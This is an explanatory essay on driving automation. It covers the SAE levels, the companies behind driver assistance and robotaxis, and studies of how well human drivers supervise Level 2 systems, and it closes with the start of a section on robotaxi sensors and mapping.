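# Driver assistance and driverless taxis: how the two are confused, and what that does to safety, law and public trust

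## The two kinds of system and the companies that built them

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle for a sustained period. The public encounters it mainly in two forms. Driver assistance, which comes in cars that people buy, controls both steering and speed, but a human remains the driver and must watch the road. A robotaxi is a taxi that an automated system drives, so its passengers don't have to watch the road. The two can look alike from the pavement, and people often use the same words for both.

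Suppose a woman drives six miles home from work on a wet Monday evening in her own car, which has a capable driver-assistance system. She switches the system on, and it steers and controls the speed while she watches the road, the mirrors and the system itself. Two miles in, a cyclist swerves out around a parked van. The system may brake, but if it doesn't, she has to, and she may get no warning that it has missed the cyclist. Near her home, roadworks have covered the lane markings, so she takes over the steering. If the car had hit the cyclist, attention would have turned first to her. Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people often presume the human supervisor is responsible for a crash, even when the automation was steering and controlling the speed.

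On Tuesday she orders a robotaxi and sits in the back with a book. The automated system has to detect the cyclist and brake. At the roadworks it may request advice from a remote employee on how to get around them, but it still steers and brakes. If a sensor fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without her help. If the car crashed, she could not be blamed for the driving, because she was a passenger. The claim would go to the companies that built and ran the vehicle, and local law would determine which of them pays.

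### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers and regulators describe this difference using terms from J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association that writes technical standards for the vehicle industries. SAE wrote the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Three of its terms matter most here.

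The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; detecting and classifying what is on the road and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing where to go and when to leave is not part of the task. SAE calls the third and fourth parts together "object and event detection and response", and most arguments about who is driving concern these two parts.

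A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in. It can be narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

*Fallback* is the response when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. Either a human takes over, or the vehicle reaches what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE treats fallback as a separate capability from driving. A system may be able to handle a freeway traffic jam but not a crash scene that blocks the lanes.

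With these terms SAE sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who handles fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system share | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
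| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE uses "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed, but people also use it for Level 2, where the system does both. SAE calls a system at Level 3, 4 or 5 an automated driving system (ADS). Robotaxis are Level 4 because they need no human to take over, but only within set areas and conditions. No system on sale or for hire reaches Level 5.

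SAE assigns levels to individual features rather than to whole cars. It gives the example of one vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance for highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks the car by itself. The person in the front seat could be a driver, a standby and a passenger at different points in one trip, depending on which feature was on.

### Where the human stops being the driver

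The most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), SAE International's one-page chart for the public, says that people are driving at Levels 0 to 2, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, but are not driving at Levels 3 to 5, even if they are in the driver's seat.

Level 2 differs from the levels above it in who watches the road. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it detects and responds to only some events, and the human has to catch the rest. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system from General Motors (GM). Its driver must be ready to take over with or without notice, for instance when something falls off the truck ahead. GM does not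 guarantee that the system will give a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks the driver's face and the system switches itself off if their attention lapses too far.

At Level 3 the system must handle every urgent event itself. It may still need a human to take over, but it must request this in good time and, under J3016, keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. According to Wendling, handing over in the middle of an emergency "doesn't make sense", and German law already reflected this. The human may therefore look away from the road but not sleep. SAE distinguishes watching from being receptive, just as a person can notice a fire alarm without watching it. It expects the person in the seat of a Level 3 car to feel the pull of a burst front tyre and act, but not to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

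While a Level 3 system is driving, the user is neither the driver nor simply a passenger. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", a role that Level 4 removes. Some Level 3 systems can pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder, but may need the human to take over on a bridge without one. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe stop by itself in either place.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, acknowledges in guidance quoted by *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job "may appear to be the same" to the average driver. Both can hold the lane equally well for an hour. The difference shows when the system misses something, because in the Level 2 car the only protection left may be a driver who stopped watching the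 road some time ago.

### What a level records

In J3016, SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer decides what the system is for and what the human must do, and those decisions determine the level. The numbers are therefore not marks out of five, though it is tempting to read them that way. SAE also holds that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level from the outside.

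A Level 5 system remains Level 5 even when it meets a road it cannot manage. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, but is failing in that role. A Level 2 system that drives for a year without an error remains Level 2 as long as its maker requires a human to supervise it. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that an advanced Level 2 system might in practice be indistinguishable from a robotaxi. Tesla's most capable driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is Level 2 because Tesla requires human supervision, however well the system drives.

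A higher level number does not mean better engineering. The driverless shuttles that have carried passengers around airports for decades count as Level 4 because they don't need a person to take over, but they run on fixed courses behind physical barriers. Level 3 driving on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder, as SAE points out.

SAE also rules out levels between the whole numbers. Suppliers now advertise "Level 2-Plus" for systems that stop at red lights or turn at junctions, to which Wendling responded, "There are no in-betweens!" A human either has to keep watching or does not. Koopman uses "2+" informally for the more capable products, but agrees that their extra abilities do not raise them above Level 2.

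The best argument for classifying systems this way is that a level commits the developer to something. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats a level together with an operational design domain as the developer's promise to the public. A company that declares Level 4 has told its customers that nobody needs to watch the road, while one that declares Level 2 has told them that they must, however good the system's record. Customers need to know this before they decide whether to pick up a phone, and they could not learn it from a score for driving skill.

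The weakness is that the manufacturer decides whether to make the promise. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in many US state laws on autonomous vehicles. These laws apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can avoid them by keeping a human nominally in charge and declaring the system Level 2.

### The case against the levels

The sharpest criticism of the levels of automation came from Canellas and Haga (2020), two researchers with a background in aviation and military automation. *Unsafe At Any Level* begins with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga argued that the levels were partly to blame for such crashes, along with drivers.

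Canellas and Haga start from the wording of Level 2, under which the system steers and controls speed and the driver performs "the remainder". In their field this is called leftover allocation, meaning that designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that a person can do the rest. The remainder is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The driver must also judge when it is appropriate to have the system on, without being able to see much of what that depends on, and must take over at once when the system fails. They compare this to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has seen the instructions, you may have to finish the work without notice, and any failure will be entirely your fault. Since the accidents are predictable from the science, they argue, a court could find that the designers should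 have foreseen them.

Canellas and Haga's point about human attention is well supported, but their inference from it to the levels is less secure. They do not show that any manufacturer designed its system a certain way because of J3016, and nothing in the standard stops a company from building a Level 2 system with strict driver monitoring and generous warnings. GM and Tesla both sold Level 2 systems in 2021 and checked on their drivers quite differently. The complaint would be better aimed at what the standard leaves out. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) points out that J3016 settles who is primarily responsible for controlling the vehicle but gives no detail on how human and system should work together from one moment to the next, which is the difficult part. A regulator that adopts the levels as its framework, as NHTSA did, still has to work out that detail.

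Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, lists further gaps in the levels. They set no requirements for moving safely from one level to another and don't specify what should happen when a Level 3 user ignores a request to take over. The standard's 2021 edition describes one response, a controlled stop in the lane, but places it outside the classification. Fernández Llorca also notes that people in the media, industry and universities use "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving" and "driverless" interchangeably. SAE advises against "self-driving" because some speakers mean that no driver is present and others mean only that a system is doing some of the driving.

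One proposal would keep the SAE levels but state the human's role more plainly: an assisted driver at Levels 1 and 2, a backup who assists the system at Level 3, and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, wanted different categories for the public because he thought SAE's reflect an engineer's view of the car rather than the driver's.

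SAE replies that critics fault the levels for not doing something they were never meant to do. J3016 classifies features by role and imposes no requirements, and SAE warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it misses the definition of Level 4. Wendling called the standard a convention that "could be other than it is", and added that people could not have the argument without it. This is a correct answer to anyone who treats the levels as a safety scale, and some of the critics concede the point. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) agrees that J3016 does not claim to be a safety standard, but warns that a vehicle that meets only the standard's minimum is unlikely to be safe.

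The reply is much weaker where the public is concerned. Wendling said that the standard is "not really aimed at the general public", yet SAE lists usefulness to the media and to public discourse among its guiding principles, and it publishes a chart for laypeople. SAE insists that the numbers imply no ranking, but a row of numbers from 0 to 5, ending in "full", looks like a ranking to most readers. Wendling also admitted that her committee, even with help from professional designers, had found no correct way to draw object and event detection and response. That is what separates Level 2 from Level 3, so the chart most people see leaves out what they most need to know.

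The standard has moved closer to its critics' position over time. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard began as a shared technical vocabulary and later added human roles, then fleet operations and remote assistance. ISO lists its joint edition with SAE as due for revision.

### Four companies

Google, Uber and Cruise set out to build cars that need no driver, while Tesla started with a system to assist drivers.

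Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and in 2016 turned it into Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo is now the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It reached 14 cities when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, but Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) add up to more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them in San Francisco. State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company is also preparing to enter Germany, where it planned to begin with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, 2026, *US robotaxi firm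 Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

Uber wanted its own robotaxis for its ride-hailing network. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of the technology. It has since returned to robotaxis as a middleman. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers use Uber to book cars driven by Waymo's system. The two cities have more than 500 of these cars between them, according to the estimates in Herger.

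GM bought Cruise in 2016 and built it into Waymo's main American rival, with a driverless service in San Francisco. The business did not recover from a crash in October 2023 that injured a pedestrian. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the engineering, which was meant for Level 4, into its own cars, where its established product was Super Cruise, a Level 2 system. As of December 2026, Cruise runs no robotaxis.

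Tesla put its Autopilot system on the road in 2015 and later added the more capable product now called FSD (Supervised). Both are Level 2. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with employees on board. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could say only that the fleet there appeared to be running fully autonomously. The service now uses two vehicles, the Cybercab and the Model Y. The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla has begun to sell to "select customers" (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). Tesla also sells the Model Y to the public with driver assistance, so a Model Y on an Austin street may be a private car whose owner has to watch the road or a taxi with nobody driving.

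Tesla's service is growing fast from a small base. For one week in late October, its cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as far each week, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla announced 1 million "unsupervised" miles at the start of September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Tesla's two totals may not be comparable, because Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the larger one includes miles that a human supervised.

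## What driver assistance leaves to the human, and how well people do it

The Level 2 system that the owner of a private Model Y has to supervise combines two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead, while lane centring makes continuous small corrections to the steering. Both use cameras, radar or other sensors to track the road and the traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, describes the technology this way in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Some owners don't know that they have adaptive cruise control. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners whose cars came with it as standard, and 17.1% believed that their cars didn't have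 it.

The driver switches the system on and can end it in several ways. Pressing the brake usually ends the speed control, as does a button or stalk. Pressing the accelerator may end it or only override it temporarily, depending on the make. In IIHS's 2024 tests, Tesla's two systems and Super Cruise also switched off lane centring whenever the driver steered by hand. The other systems let the driver steer within the lane and then continued centring the car. IIHS prefers this second design because drivers who lose the assistance whenever they steer may learn not to steer.

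*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the system can stop driving properly, limits and failures. At a limit, such as heavy rain or a junction the system cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over and then switches off. In a failure, the display still shows the system as active and gives no warning, but the car does not respond properly to what is in front of it. The driver has to be ready to take over in both cases, but in a failure has to notice the problem first.

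A stationary car in the lane is the clearest example of a hazard that drivers must still detect themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes of this kind in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with its hands-free system switched on hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Because cars like these routinely slow down for other traffic, drivers can easily forget that the manufacturer never promised the system would detect every vehicle.

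### From a single lane to a whole journey

The simplest Level 2 systems keep the car in its lane on a main road and require the driver to hold the wheel throughout. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which features in much of the research below, was one of these. Hands-free systems such as Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that drivers have covered that distance in five years. Ford's next version is meant to drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges and interchanges, and Ford says it prepares the way for point-to-point driving. Levin, in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, sees this as a direct challenge to Tesla, which has had little competition away from highways.

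With FSD (Supervised), the driver enters a destination and starts the system, and the car then steers, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions until it arrives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says that the car performs 100% of the dynamic driving task while the driver monitors it. This contradicts SAE's definitions, which count monitoring the road as part of that task. The mistake is understandable, because on most trips the driver's monitoring has no visible effect.

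Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, estimates that he relies on Tesla's Full Self-Driving about 95% of the time. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes one trip in which his Model Y drove through neighbourhood streets, passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked at the top. He was responsible for the car throughout the trip. His Uber driving score rose from 70% to 98%, but that score reflects things like braking and acceleration and doesn't measure how closely he was watching.

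Supervising driver assistance is harder in a city than on a motorway, so the human's job gets harder as assistance spreads into towns. Pedestrians and cyclists cross the car's path, parked vans hide them, and the rules change from one junction to the next. Nkusi and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who appears from behind an obstruction leaves less time to start braking.

### How the car checks on its driver

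Manufacturers know that drivers stop watching the road, and they have built two main ways to check. The older one is a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures turning force on the wheel. Autopilot in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 used only this check. If the sensor detected no hands for a short time, the screen showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to apply a slight force to the wheel. The driver could clear the reminder by turning the wheel a little, tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial. If the driver did nothing, stronger alarms followed, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

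A torque sensor detects force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave that Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and reported the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough. A driver looking at a phone, meanwhile, could satisfy the check by nudging the wheel. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Tesla owners in 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues also said the check was easy to get around, and that some of them knowingly did so.

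The newer method is a camera that follows the driver's eyes or head. Tesla now relies on one, according to TechSpot. Nkusi and colleagues built a monitor for their experiments using limits from official documents, so it gives a good idea of current practice. It warned drivers who looked away for 5 seconds without a break, following UN Regulation 171, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, following the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Drivers could cancel a warning for a single long look away by glancing at the road for a fifth of a second, but had to look for 2 seconds to cancel one for accumulated looks.

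So a driver could look away for nearly a third of the time without hearing an alert. A camera also cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. Automatic steering may also stop drivers from looking at the road in the way that steering requires. In ordinary driving the eyes guide the hands, but *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the system steers. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than they did when steering themselves, and then swerved more when they had to take over to get around an obstacle.

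#### The 2024 ratings and what came after

IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive in March 2024. Its engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in the hands-free cars, held a foam block about the size of a phone. They wanted the car to give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and to add a third kind or start slowing within 20. If the driver still did nothing, the car had to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

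Of the 14 systems IIHS tested, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. These are the ratings for six of them:

| System (model tested) | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate (LS) | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise (GMC Sierra) | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise (Mustang Mach-E) | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
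| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist (S90) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

When the test driver looked away with both hands full, Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems gave no two-part alert within 15 seconds. Three, including Lexus's cheaper system, never took any emergency action. IIHS was somewhat encouraged that at least one system did well in every category, which meant that the remedies already existed.

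Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14. They reacted at once when an engineer covered the camera or the driver's face, but did not notice that the driver's hands were full. Both of the fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated involved Ford's Mach-E. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash partly to distraction, probably from a phone, which it blamed on overreliance on the hands-free system. The car was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and the agency also blamed Ford for a design that allowed this. Impairment played a part too, so the crash is not a clean test of the camera, but it does show that a high monitoring score does not guarantee an attentive driver.

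The ratings are now old. IIHS still listed only these 14 systems in January 2026, and the Tesla software it tested predates a December 2023 recall. The rules have changed more than the ratings. UN Regulation 171 requires new systems to detect where the driver is looking and, in return, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Many cars on the road still have systems approved under an earlier regulation, and these typically check only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

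In the United States, the NTSB (2026) told the transport secretary that federal oversight of partial automation was insufficient and recommended stronger performance standards and better detection of distracted drivers. In September, a Democratic member of Congress pressed federal regulators about drivers sleeping in Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

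### The seconds after something goes wrong

At 110 km/h a car travels about 30.6 metres every second. Suppose a driver glances at a message for two seconds, and the traffic ahead stops just as the glance begins. The car covers 61 metres before the driver looks up. Reacting takes perhaps another 1.5 seconds, or 46 metres. The car has then travelled about 107 metres, roughly the length of a football pitch, without slowing. Firm braking, at 5 metres per second squared, takes another 93 metres to stop it. A driver who looks away for the full 5 seconds that the camera in Munich allowed would travel almost 200 metres before braking.

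The assumed reaction time is short for someone who first has to work out what is happening. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) cites research from Virginia Tech in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds. Those drivers were responding to an alert, which they would not get in a silent failure, though a driver who is already watching may need much less time.

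The best evidence on real takeovers comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video of the road and records from the car. Wang and Zhou excluded some, such as those in which the driver was only turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206. When drivers braked or steered to take over, they started before the system switched off 65.6% of the time. The typical lead was less than a tenth of a second, which suggests that the driver's action often ended the assistance.

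Taking over did not end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on that vehicle when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the takeover was shorter than the lowest in the five seconds before. They estimate that half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

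The time to collision can keep falling after a driver takes over, even when the driver has the situation under control. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the lorry holds its speed, steady braking of just over 1.25 metres per second squared will avoid a crash. But the time to collision will still fall at first unless the driver brakes at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. The measurements do show that a safety assessment should not stop at the moment the human takes over, because the human's braking takes time to work.

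Wang and Zhou also watched the videos of 749 dangerous cases. In 43%, the car was closing fast on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those, a vehicle plainly visible ahead in the video was missing from the car's data, appeared there late or did not match it. Although the recordings cannot show which component was at fault, they show that the driver sometimes has information the system lacks, which is why a driver is needed.

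The dataset contains only takeovers, so these figures leave out cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't. The researchers also collected the data through openpilot, a driver-assistance package, partly from users who contributed their own drives. I expect these users to be more interested in the technology than the average owner, and perhaps more alert to its faults.

### Why a better system gets less supervision

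In the autumn of 2012, Google's engineers thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try, so they lent Lexus cars to employees for the freeway part of their commute. The employees merged onto the freeway by hand and switched the system on once they were in a lane. They came home less tired, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. They had all signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew that a camera was recording them, but one man still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

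In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, showed reporters videos of employees behind the wheel putting on make-up, using their phones and napping at up to 56 mph. He said that a couple of days after the nap, the company dropped the idea of handing control back to drivers, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Krafcik dated the tests to 2013, and the trial seems to have lasted only a few weeks. Google had planned a highway product as a quick way into the market, but gave that up and set out to build cars that need no driver.

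Krafcik later concluded from the trial that improving a driver-assistance system makes people more inclined to rely on it beyond what it can do. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* goes further, concluding that a Level 2 system is either too faulty to be useful or good enough to be dangerous. The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. Waymo's accounts give no number of participants or rate of inattention, the trial made no comparison with ordinary commuting, and Waymo sells driverless rides, the alternative to driver assistance. The accounts also don't mention any alarm that sounded when a driver looked away. The trial showed that a promise to pay attention and a camera in the car were not enough to keep drivers attentive, but it did not test whether stricter monitoring would work.

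Simple arithmetic illustrates Krafcik's lesson. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year in a car that needs the driver to step in once in 10,000 miles will face about one emergency a year. At an average of 30 mph, that is more than 300 hours of watching for each emergency. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, the same driver will face one about every seven years. Each uneventful trip gives the driver reason to expect another, and the driver gets almost no practice at stepping in. Canellas and Haga add that people who rarely operate a system lose the skill to do so, and that once they accept an automated judgement, they tend not to look for evidence against it.

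A more reliable system can reduce crashes even if it makes drivers less attentive. The number of crashes from missed failures depends on how often the system fails and what share of those failures the driver misses. If the system fails a tenth as often and drivers miss twice as large a share, such crashes fall by four fifths. The danger is greatest where reliability has improved enough to put people at ease but not enough to make up for their inattention. To tell whether a particular car is in that range, we need to know how quickly attention declines in practice as well as how often the system fails.

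### What drivers do over weeks of use

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes a study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab in which 10 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for a month. At first they were about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers corrected these figures after finding errors in how they had coded the video. They went through all the Volvo footage again and left out a second car whose data had not had the same checks.

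A larger Volvo study, with 29 drivers, only partly repeated the result. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. In two groups, the distraction grew during the month. In the third, which drove after Volvo had updated the lane centring and the attention reminders, it stayed level at more than 30% of the time. The researchers had recruited that group differently, choosing people who did a lot of highway driving, so they could not tell whether the updates had made the difference. Drivers in all these studies chose when to switch the system on. If they did so on quiet stretches of road, where a glance away is less risky, the road conditions may explain some of the extra distraction.

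Drivers in the Tesla study learned how long they could wait before responding to an attention warning. Over a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the 14 drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first reminder because the driver was too slow. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers also looked away more, and had both hands off the wheel more, in the seconds around each reminder.

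Both studies used cars that are now old, and with 43 volunteers in total, they were too small to measure any effect on crashes. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure. A long lapse of attention is more dangerous than a short one, so the Tesla drivers may have been safer having shorter lapses more often. But if short lapses come often enough, the moments of attention between them do little good. Two years later, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quotes an IIHS vice-president, Jessica Jermakian, on adaptive cruise control and lane centring: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

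### Rare failures with a modern monitor

Nkusi and colleagues studied what happens when a system with a good driver monitor finally fails. In a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, 45 people each completed five 25-minute drives on an urban commute, one or two days apart. The simulated car had the eye-tracking monitor described above, and a tablet with videos and a quiz lay within reach. For 22 of the drivers, the system worked perfectly. For the other 23, the car reached its limits five times on each drive, each time announcing that it could not continue and giving the driver 4 seconds to take over.

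Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning. A construction barrier blocked the lane beyond a 10 km/h sign, and the car kept going. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier, which is plenty of time for someone watching the road. Of the 22 drivers whose system had worked perfectly until then, 19 did nothing until they had passed the sign, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of those eight hit the barrier. Of the 23 drivers who were used to taking over, 15 waited until after the sign, four came that close, and one crashed. This second group also reacted faster overall.

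The result fits the theory that people pay less attention to reliable systems, but the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, and did not assign people to them at random. The group with the perfect system already trusted it more before the first drive, when nobody had yet encountered a limit, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The samples were also small, young and mostly male. Whatever explains the difference, three people out of 45 hit a large, visible obstacle at town speed, with a monitor that followed current rules. By 2024 about 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had partial automation, so even a rare lapse would happen to a great many people.

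### Can drivers be kept attentive?

Some of the evidence is more hopeful, including some from the same studies. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study at IIHS, took the fall in escalations as proof that reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The drivers learned to do what the system rewarded, which was tugging the wheel, so a system that rewarded watching the road might teach them to do that instead. In the Munich study, drivers' eyes were off the road about 20% of the time on both the first and last drives. Nkusi and colleagues think the monitor kept that figure down, but they had no group without a monitor to confirm it. In the group with the perfect system, single glances away tended to get longer, although total time looking away did not.

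Wang and Zhou studied drivers on real roads, so their findings give a better reason for optimism. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the one ahead faster than a human driver would have allowed. An attentive supervisor would do the same, and nobody prompted them. However, accounting for this improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, and the dataset leaves out drivers who failed to take over in time.

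There is less evidence that training helps. Mohammad and colleagues cite research in which drivers who understood their system accurately kept safer distances and responded faster in some situations, though not at every level of automation. They also note that dealership training, when buyers get any, is usually brief. Understanding a system does not keep a person alert through 300 uneventful hours, and Google's employees had lapses in attention even though they knew they were supposed to watch.

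Practice may do more than instruction. The Munich drivers who took over five times a trip were regularly reminded of the car's limits, and they checked the instrument display more often than the others did. Nkusi and colleagues recommend that manufacturers make their systems overcautious, so that they announce a possible limit early instead of trying to continue, and that driver monitoring become stricter when a driver's glances away are getting longer. This advice is commercially difficult to follow because people buy these systems to be interrupted less, and the company's car would hand back control in places where a competitor's would keep driving.

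## What replaces the driver in a robotaxi

A robotaxi has no driver to hand control back to. In a Level 2 car, the driver handles whatever the automation misses and moves the car out of the way if it breaks down. A robotaxi company has to do both by other means. Waymo has published a good deal about how it does this and is the source of most of the public detail.

### Sensors, maps and a check on each path

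Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and the colour of a traffic light, but dirt or heavy rain can spoil the picture. Lidar measures distances precisely, even in the dark, by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves and can track a moving object through rain, fog or dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls the combination indispensable. When different kinds of sensor cover the same patch of road, bad conditions are less likely to hide a cyclist from all of them.

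Before Waymo opens in a city, it drives the streets and builds a detailed three-dimensional map of kerbs, lane markings, crossings and signals. The car finds its position by matching its sensor data to the map, which leaves more computing power for things that move or have changed. A mismatch may mean the road has changed. In a safety report on an earlier generation of cars, Waymo (2020) said the car could then take another route and alert the operations centre, which would inform the rest of the fleet.

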